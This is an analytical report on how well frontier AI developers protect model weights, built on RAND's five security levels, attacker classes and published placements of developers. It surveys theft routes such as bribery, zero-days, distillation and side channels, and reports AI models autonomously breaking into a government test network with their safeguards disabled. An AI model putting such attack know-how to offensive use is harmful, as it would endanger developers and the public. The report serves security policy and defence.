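# Estimating the security gap between the best- and worst-protected frontier AI developers

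## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

Frontier AI developers are companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. The weights of a developer's newest model are among its most valuable assets, and developers differ in how well they protect them. Outsiders compare developers using five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, defined by how capable an attacker a system can likely stop. A placement assigns a developer to one of these levels, and the security gap is the difference in level between the best- and worst-protected frontier developers. Outsiders have to infer placements from company policies, known incidents and press reports, so any figure for the gap is an estimate, and its reliability depends first on what the scale measures.

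### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. They can also alter it, for instance by training it further on new data, which usually takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Ordinary users of a closed model have no direct access to the weights, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains. They send text through a website or a programming interface and get text back. The developer's usage logs and account bans are not part of the weights, so a stolen copy runs without them.

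Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent for a trained model to process a thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The sum a thief saves has probably risen since 2024, because frontier training compute has been growing roughly fivefold a year, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research know-how. The follow-up also notes that a stolen training technique helps only a group with the computers, data and engineers to use it, whereas a weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability". The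 holder still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how the weights fit together), though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may discover the theft late or never, and it cannot switch off a model on someone else's machines. Once the weights circulate online, anyone who downloads them can share them further. Nevo and colleagues noted that by 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

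Rival companies, criminals and intelligence services might all want a copy of a frontier model's weights. Rival companies have already shown a strong interest in the capabilities of American models. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had run industrial-scale campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The firms used distillation, which *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes as capturing a model's outputs and training a different model on them. Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights, so the warning is good evidence of motive but not of weight theft. Criminals could sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it, and an intelligence service could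 use it without the developer seeing any queries.

### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the resources used for a single operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
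| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, legitimate access |
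| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

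The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, which makes the top budget a million times the bottom one. Budget alone understates even the tenfold increases, because staff and time grow as well. An OC3 gang has ten people for some months, while an OC4 operation has a hundred people for a year. For states, budget is a poor guide to effort, because a government that has already developed a way into a common piece of software can use it on one more target at little extra cost.

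The classes describe operations, so one government can appear in two of them. Each of the leading cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful they care about most. OC3 includes both disgruntled researchers, who can already log in but may have no hacking skill or money, and criminal syndicates, which have skill and money but start from outside. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the safeguards only partly overlap.

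### Thirty-eight routes and their odds

An attacker needs only one route that works. Nevo and colleagues list 38 possible routes, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. Four categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example through a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four are physical access, the supply chain, human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planting a spy as a job candidate), and harder ways of reaching data, such as wiretaps or reading the electromagnetic signals a computer gives off. Spending on one category does not protect against the others, so a developer with excellent software security is still exposed to an employee who takes a bribe.

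For each vector and each class of attacker, the report has a score from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a band of probability. A 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. Seven of the 38 rows give the flavour:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
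| Finding and using a single zero-day (a flaw unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks (such as reading leaked signals) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These scores assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they don't estimate the chance of success against a well-defended developer. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. Each score refers to one operation. If a vector works 30 per cent of the time and five attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 per cent.

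The scores come from expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They collected estimates, circulated provisional scores for comment and then held workshops for the experts to debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues describe the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. They overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the claim, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

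The report claims only modest confidence in its estimates, and less for stronger attackers. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed widely about physical, supply-chain and human attacks, and about what states can do. On the AI-specific vectors, most agreed only that nobody knew. For example, they gave distillation a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success for an OC3 attacker, the class that includes industrial spies, and two years later US agencies were describing it as an industrial practice. The report had marked that row as liable to change fast. Its count of vectors that only states can use also varies, from "about a dozen" in the summary to eight in the main text and nine by a count of the full table.

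Nevo and colleagues expect that if the scores are wrong, they are too low. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies at home has a much harder task than the scores imply.

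### The five levels

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker, SL1 to OC1, SL2 to OC2, and so on. RAND also describes a benchmark for each level, a list of security controls that experts judged to be roughly the minimum for stopping that class. RAND first placed each control at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack that the control counters. OC3 is the first class to score above 1 on bribery, so a programme against insider threats appears at SL3. OC4 is the first to score above 1 on side-channel attacks, so shielding against the simplest of them appears at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists by hand after further rounds with the experts.

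A system at **SL1** can likely thwart amateur attacks. Its controls include a second proof of identity at login, a log of who has opened sensitive files, and basic security training for new staff. A company gets much of this by using a modern cloud provider.

**SL2** can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning attacks that take moderate effort or have no particular target. The developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, tracks every copy on its network and brings in outside reviewers. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

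A developer at **SL3** can likely stop cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The developer also needs two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will get through one.

At **SL4** the opponent is a state. A system at this level can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. Software alone is no longer trusted, so hardware has to limit how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which protects the weights even while a chip is using them. The number of independent layers rises to four. If the press account relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) is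 right, OpenAI and Anthropic have yet to reach this level.

**SL5** is defined more cautiously than the other levels. The developer needs only a plausible claim that its system would stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. The model's weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and there are eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged this level "currently not possible". RAND's later study *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running finished models that builders could start on today with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It would not cover training and research, which also need protection.

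The levels are cumulative. Each benchmark from SL2 upward includes all the controls of the levels below it, so a company with SL4 hardware and SL1 passwords is not at SL4. People disagree about how to place a company that has most but not all of a level's controls. The levels are also ordinal. SL4 is stronger than SL3, but the step from SL3 to SL4 is not necessarily equal to the step from SL2 to SL3, so an average of several companies' levels has no clear meaning.

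As with the scores, experts agreed less about the benchmarks for the higher levels. They converged on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and level definitions unchanged, adding only the label WSL to distinguish the levels for weights from a parallel set for know-how.

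### Why the gap matters

A thief who wants a capability, and does not care whose model supplies it, will go to the weakest developer whose model is good enough. Suppose the thief needs a model of at least capability *c*. If developer *i* has security level *sᵢ* and its best model has capability *cᵢ*, the protection that counts is

min { *sᵢ* : *cᵢ* ≥ *c* },

the lowest level among all developers that have such a model. Take three developers with equally good models, two at SL3 and one at SL2. A criminal syndicate that would probably fail against the first two has a fair chance against the third. If one of the SL3 companies spends heavily and climbs to SL4, the syndicate's prospects do not change at all. They worsen only when the SL2 company improves, or when its model falls behind what the thief needs.

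The argument is weaker when the thief cares whose model it is. A spy agency may want one particular company's model, and an extortionist may prefer the richest victim. Thieves also have to guess which developer has the weakest security, and their evidence may be no better than the public's. And the gap matters only for capabilities that no developer has given away. Once a company publishes a model's weights, as Nevo and colleagues note, guarding particular copies no longer has any value, and anyone content with that model can download it.

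The gap's position on the scale matters as much as its size. If the best developer is at SL3 and the worst at SL2, the difference benefits criminal gangs and insiders. If the best is at SL4 and the worst at SL3, the gap is still one level, but it benefits intelligence services running standard operations, with budgets of up to $10 million per operation. If the best is at SL4 and the worst at SL2, a gang with $1 million could likely steal the worst developer's model weights, while a state with ten times the money would probably fail to steal the best developer's.

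## What it means to say a developer is at a given level

Two assessors who agree on every fact about a developer can still give it ratings two levels apart, because RAND's definitions do not specify whether a level describes results or safeguards, how to combine strong and weak areas, which models and copies count, or how long a rating stays valid. Some of these choices raise or lower all developers together, which does not distort an estimate of the gap, but others create a gap or hide one.

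### Outcome or checklist

For each security level, RAND gives the class of attacker that would likely fail and a list of controls. An assessor can therefore judge a company by whether that attacker would fail or by whether the company has the controls. These two tests give different results when a company skips a listed control but gets the same protection another way, or when it has every control but runs them badly.

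RAND defines a level by the security outcome a developer achieves, and treats its checklists as evidence of that outcome. It calls judging real systems "a challenging and even controversial task", and offers the lists as a way to spot companies that consistently fall short of what experts expect. A company that reaches the same goals by slightly different means does not count as falling short.

At least one developer explicitly uses the outcome reading. In its safety framework, the developer promises security "generally aligned with" a given RAND level, and a footnote explains that this refers to RAND's goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the framework, calls the wording vague. It is also hard for outsiders to show that the developer has broken this promise, because finding a missing control is not enough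 to prove it.

The outcome reading depends on a number that RAND never set. Suppose a developer has an 80 per cent chance of stopping any single syndicate operation. If four syndicates try in a year, independently of each other, the chance that it stops all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The developer would likely thwart any one syndicate but would probably lose its weights within the year. The SL3 phrase "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" is also ambiguous, because a company might be safe from gangs but vulnerable to its own staff. RAND's checklist resolves this by including measures against both.

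A checklist is easier to verify because each item, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, is either in place or not. But the link between the list and the result rests on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed about some of the most important items. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which some thought very useful and cheap and others thought useless and crippling.

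Later work has tried to strengthen the link. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts to rate attacks for their parallel scale for research know-how, judging how feasible each attack was and how far a company could mitigate it. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This is more systematic than a general discussion, but it still measures opinion.

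*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) for the SL5 Task Force, goes further towards something an auditor could test. The task force is a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The draft presents SL5 as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. Where RAND asks for an isolated network, the draft requires connections between two sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each validated to a named federal standard.

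Even so, a company could pass every check in the draft and still not know whether it is at SL5. Version 0.1 concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare and leaves many other necessary controls for later. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to withstand a top-priority state operation.

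### Strong areas and weak areas

Real companies protect some areas better than others, so an assessor needs a rule for combining many scores into one. In an example with two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each area's score is the highest level whose controls the company meets there.

| Area | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage and access | 4 | 3 |
| Software and networks | 4 | 2 |
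| Buildings and hardware | 4 | 2 |
| Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Suppliers | 2 | 2 |

Three plausible rules give three different gaps.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest area | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the areas | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Highest level that most areas reach | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The weakest-area rule fits RAND's account of theft best, since a thief needs only one route. But Alder's strong areas still stop some thieves, even though they do not raise its level under this rule. A gang that is good at hacking but has no contacts among staff or suppliers would probably fail at Alder and might well succeed at Birch.

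The average reflects those strong areas, but 3.2 means little on an ordinal scale. Averaging also requires deciding how much each area should count, and a simple average counts a supplier check as much as control over the model weights themselves. RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security. The majority rule is worse for this purpose because it ignores the two areas where Alder is easiest to steal from.

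A weakest-link rule can also give absurd results if taken literally. RAND's SL1 list includes screens that lock when a computer is idle, so a company with every other control up to SL4 but no screen locks would fall below SL1. It makes more sense to look for the weakest *route* to the weights. One safeguard can compensate for the lack of another on the same route, so whether a missing control matters depends on what other controls are there. If two independent layers each let through one attack in five, together they let through one in 25, and removing either one raises that to one in five.

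Even a rating based on the weakest route can overstate a company's security. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of success on each of ten independent routes, and the resources to try them all, the chance of getting in is about 40 per cent.

Outsiders rarely see every area. Under the weakest-area rule, a developer's level can be no higher than the lowest score they know of, but an area they haven't seen could make it lower. Someone who knew only the first three rows of the table would put Alder at SL4 and Birch at SL2, a gap of two levels, although the full table shows no gap.

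### Which models and which copies

A developer keeps several models in several places, and protection can be good in one setting and poor in another. The statement "this developer is at SL3" is therefore incomplete without the setting it applies to. RAND considered five settings: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation that runs the model.

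A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a developer's security level depends on how it protects every copy. The SL2 checklist already requires developers to keep weights off laptops, but *Security*, a presentation published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects developers to move them back into data centres. On a strict reading, a developer with weights on even one laptop is below SL2, however secure its data centres are.

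The same goes for rented data centres. If a cloud company's technicians can reach the machines that hold the weights, the cloud company's hiring and physical security are part of the developer's security. Two developers that rent from the same provider share some of their weaknesses, which tends to narrow the gap between them. For Thiergart and colleagues, every facility on the protected network, including remote offices, has to meet the full requirements. They confine the weights to smaller enclosures within that network, each inside a single building.

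Their draft applies to "covered models", those above a capability threshold that the developer itself sets. Two developers could both truthfully claim SL5 for their covered models while one of them covers far fewer. A developer may also protect its older models less than its newest ones. If it guards its best unreleased model at SL4 and last year's model at SL2, while a rival keeps everything at SL2, the gap is two levels for a thief who needs the newest capabilities and zero for one who would settle for last year's.

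A developer's algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind its models, need a separate security level from its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. They list 44 ways to steal insights, six of them new to their study, such as drawing a researcher out in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. A researcher who explains a training trick at a party has leaked an insight, but nobody has copied a weight file, so it would be a mistake to count that leak against the company's weight security.

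### The date of a placement

A placement based on outcomes can become outdated even if the company changes nothing, because attackers get better or cheaper, whereas a placement based on a checklist stays accurate until the company changes its controls. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and AI models have since become good at carrying out attacks themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested this on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier AISI networks had a weak path built in for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had no such path and its security was stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps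 helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It was only in April that AISI reported the first model to complete an easier network from start to finish, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts.

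An amateur's $1,000 budget (OC1) would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, and an OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for nearly 60. But the test does not show that amateurs can now defeat companies at SL2. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access. RAND's SL2 list includes qualified security staff who are always available and a plan for rapid response to incidents, so Zero Energy lacked part of what defines an SL2 company.

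AISI also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. A criminal who wants the same help has to get round those safeguards or use an open-weight model, which anybody can download. On AISI's easier network, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Long runs there cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper runs did not necessarily succeed. If the seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that an earlier comparison of this kind could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

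Outcome placements therefore go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and two models released soon afterwards were above the trend.

AI has probably weakened protection less at the higher levels. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 per cent with Sol to 63 per cent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as elite. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 had skilled staff and stocks of unknown software flaws before these models existed. So AI probably helps an amateur more than an intelligence agency,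 and matters more for a placement at SL2 than for one at SL4.

### Choices that leave the gap alone

A choice leaves the gap unchanged only if it moves both companies by the same number of levels. Some corrections nearly do this. If RAND's scores are too low, as its experts feared, attackers are stronger than the scores imply, and every developer is somewhat less secure than it looks. A stricter reading of "likely" would also lower every developer's security rating somewhat.

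A correction applied equally to every company can still change the gap, because levels come in whole steps. Suppose one company stops 90 per cent of syndicate operations and another stops 70 per cent, and both easily qualify for SL2. If "likely" means more than 60 per cent, both are at SL3 and the gap is zero. If it means more than 80 per cent, the second company is at SL2 and the gap is one level. If it means more than 95 per cent, both are at SL2 and the gap is zero again.

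Cheaper AI-driven attacks can change the gap between developers even though every developer faces the same models, because these attacks mainly come through software and networks, and companies differ in how much depends on that area. If Alder and Birch each lose one level for software and networks, Alder has a 3 there and Birch a 1. Alder's weakest areas are still its staff and suppliers, so under the weakest-area rule it stays at SL2 while Birch falls to SL1, which opens a gap of one level where there was none. Under the majority rule, Alder falls from 4 to 3 and Birch stays at 2, so the gap shrinks from two levels to one. The difference between the averages stays at one. A frontier developer may also reduce the effect of these attacks by using its newest model to look for weaknesses in its own network before anyone else can use the model, and the developer with the strongest model gains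 most from this.

The scoring rule and the choice between outcome and checklist also affect companies differently. Switching from a checklist to outcomes helps a company with unusual but effective safeguards and hurts one that has every control on paper but runs them badly. The choice of which models and copies to assess matters most for developers that protect their newest model much better than their others. An assessor who applies different choices to different companies can report a gap where none exists, for instance by comparing one developer's outcome-based level in 2024 with another's level in late 2026.

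## Published estimates of where developers stand

Few people have publicly placed frontier developers on RAND's scale, and most of those who have did it in a sentence or two. The earliest of the five placements in the table below is from Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimated security levels as background to AI 2027, a scenario of AI development through the end of 2027. A month later Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave her own estimate in the talk *Security*. Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rated the frontier companies as a group. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Faisal gives a detailed second-hand account of that report.

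| Assessor and date | Developers | Level | Evidence offered | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Most frontier developers, unnamed | Between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" | Worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 |
| Dean, April 2025, describing December 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2, on Dean's own version of the scale | Assumed number of staff who can reach the weights | None stated |
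| Dean, same forecast | Google | Perhaps 3 | It is a more established company | None stated |
| Dean, same forecast | The leading Chinese developer, under a pseudonym | 0 | Open release of models, little incentive to spend on security | None stated |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most frontier developers, unnamed | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few perhaps starting on SL4 | Personal estimate | Dealings with the companies; no inspection described |
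| Thiergart, same talk | Some frontier developers, unnamed | "Much lower" | Personal estimate | As above |
| Bearman, May 2026 | Frontier companies as a group | "Broadly equivalent" to SL3 | None for the level itself | None stated |
| Reviews in the Financial Times, December 2026, as Faisal relays them | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below SL3 | Two unnamed sources who knew of the reviews | No internal access, according to Anthropic |

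None of these estimates includes a control-by-control assessment that a reader could rework. The estimates for the big Western companies are similar, at SL2 or SL3. There is much less information about the least-protected developers, whose security affects the size of the gap as much as that of the best-protected.

### What the assessors could see

In 2022, Ladish and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's entire security team. By the time of the talk, the team had a few dozen people and expected to double soon, so his own experience was out of date. A note in the published version of the talk says that his comments on Anthropic reflect an outsider's understanding. He had also talked to the people who wrote RAND's report, though he stressed that he was speaking for himself. RAND had published only a ten-page interim version by then, and the full report was months away.

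Ladish guessed that most companies were reasonably safe from opportunistic attackers but not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, which amounts to SL2 with part of SL3. He added that protection against the criminals might "vary by company quite a bit". Because his guess covers only "most" companies, it doesn't limit how large the gap could be, since the best- or worst-protected company may be an exception.

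He also gave a reason to expect the gap to grow. He guessed that reaching SL5 would cost a company about a third of its total budget. Any company that paid would fall behind its competitors, so he expected that even if a few did, others would not. He thought ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to reach SL3, and some to reach SL4.

Thiergart probably had the best current view of the industry. The SL5 Task Force brings together about 40 people from across the industry, and in her talk she mentions impressions from dealing with the companies. She warned that nobody states these levels publicly and that the figures were her own estimate. Apart from Dean's zero for the leading Chinese company, hers is the only one of the five placements that puts some developers well below the rest. She said a few companies were perhaps "starting to be doing some SL4", while some others seemed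 to be "much lower". Since the levels are cumulative, a company that has begun on SL4 is still at SL3 at best. If "much lower" means SL1, the gap in May 2025 was two levels.

She did not name the companies she meant. The talk covers only developers that keep their weights closed, and it is mostly about what American companies and their government should do, so she may well have had Western laggards in mind. In that case, the gap could reach two levels without any Chinese developer in the comparison. But "much lower" could also mean a weak SL2.

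Bearman places the industry at SL3 in half a sentence of an essay arguing that companies should protect their most dangerous internal models better than the ones they sell. That argument needs only a single level for the whole industry. Bearman also writes that a run of mistakes at Anthropic in early 2026 demonstrated "a low baseline security posture", which is in some tension with SL3. Both could be true if the company guards its weights much better than its other systems, though Bearman does not say so. The essay appeared in *The Attack Surface*, a newsletter from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) whose posts give their authors' individual views, not the institute's.

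In a footnote to the essay, Bearman notes that some measures at Anthropic come closer to SL4, which he found because the company had described them in a public risk report. He found hints of similar steps at OpenAI but less public detail. An assessor who credits only what companies publish would rate Anthropic higher here even if the two companies had identical safeguards, and this problem affects every outside assessment.

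### A zero for the leading Chinese developer

Of the five estimates, only Dean's forecast gives a figure for a Chinese developer. For December 2024, it puts the leading American company, which it calls OpenBrain, at level 2 and the leading Chinese company, which it calls DeepCent, at level 0. RAND's scale starts at SL1, so a 0 means the company could not be relied on to stop even an amateur with $1,000.

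Dean's levels differ slightly from RAND's. A company reaches a given level on Dean's scale if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing frontier weights in under two months. RAND says only that a system at SL3 can "likely" stop the attacker, so a company that defeats nine syndicate operations out of ten would meet RAND's standard for SL3 but not Dean's. Dean's two-month limit makes a level easier to reach, because RAND gives a syndicate several months. The higher probability threshold probably matters more, so Dean's 2 for OpenAI and Anthropic could be a low SL3 on RAND's scale.

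Dean bases that 2 on the risk from insiders, assuming that around 1,000 employees at the leading American companies could interact with model weights in their daily work. Dean argues that a company cannot robustly stop a bribed or disgruntled employee when so many have access, so it fails at level 3 whatever its defences against outside hackers. The argument is sound if the assumed number is anywhere near right. Some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to the low tens of people. Dean gives Google a possible 3 because it is a more established technology company, but does not estimate how many of its staff could reach the weights.

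The case for scoring Chinese developers at 0 is weaker. Dean argues that DeepSeek publishes its models and follows closely behind the American leaders, so Chinese companies had little reason to invest in security before 2026. That lack of incentive explains why a company would not guard weights it is about to give away, but not how it protects its models before release. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary office security, and a company can get much of SL1 by using a modern cloud provider. Everything Dean cites is consistent with a Chinese developer being at SL1 or even SL2.

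Taken at face value, the forecast implies a gap of three levels in December 2024, with Google at 3 and the leading Chinese company at 0. Other companies may have been weaker than the Chinese leader. But both figures are uncertain, because Google's 3 is qualified with "might" and the 0 is based only on incentives.

The appendix to the forecast also gives decimal values, which show how much the whole-number gap depends on rounding. Dean rounds every value down.

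| Date | US leader | Chinese leader | Difference | Difference in whole levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 3.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

In Dean's estimates, the gap shrinks from two whole levels in 2024 to one by the end of 2025, but the difference between the decimal estimates hardly changes. The forecast narrowing is therefore mostly a result of rounding.

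Dean predicted that the security gap would drop to zero in 2026 because China would start merging its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of the year, with state help to raise security against American sabotage. In September 2026 US agencies were still describing six separate Chinese AI firms, so the merger does not seem to have happened on schedule, and the forecast of equal security has lost its main support. The US part of the forecast has been more accurate. Dean expected the leading US developer to be slightly above level 3 by now, and the reviews in the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below that level.

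Dean says polls of security professionals informed several of the forecasts. In the larger poll, at a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. None of the poll questions reproduced in the forecast was about the security level any company had reached. The polls support the view that American companies were well short of SL5, but the placements are Dean's own judgement.

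### The Financial Times report

The newest estimate is the only one reportedly based on dedicated security reviews. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or just below level 3. The newspaper described the companies as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, and warned that theft of their most advanced models could lead to catastrophic misuse.

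*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes two former American officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied the security practices of OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

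Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its requests for comment.

Anthropic's reply also matters because it is the only passage in Faisal's account that identifies RAND as the reviewer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the standard that the reviewers applied. No account cites a published RAND document, and none gives the date of the reviews, the models they covered or the rule for combining strong and weak areas.

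The second-hand accounts differ in other ways too:

- Mehta's summary puts both companies "below" Level 3, while the body of the same article has them "at or below" it. Without the word "just", a company could be at SL1.
- ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account, describes the reviews as new and as carried out at the two companies. That could suggest inspectors on the premises, which would contradict Anthropic, but the wording is loose enough to mean only that the companies were the subject.
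- Zougkalas (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account, has the two sources familiar with the results themselves and gives the level as the third or slightly lower, which agrees with Faisal.

All of these articles retell one newspaper story, so their agreement doesn't make the story more reliable. "At or just below" is the best-supported wording because Faisal, EconoTimes, ynet and Zougkalas all use some version of it.

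The phrase covers two levels, because on a strict reading of RAND's cumulative levels, a company just below SL3 is at SL2, even if it lacks only one or two of the SL3 controls. The report applies the same phrase to OpenAI and Anthropic, so both could be at SL3, both could be at SL2, or one could be a level above the other. The gap between them is therefore either zero or one level, and the report gives no way to tell which company would be ahead.

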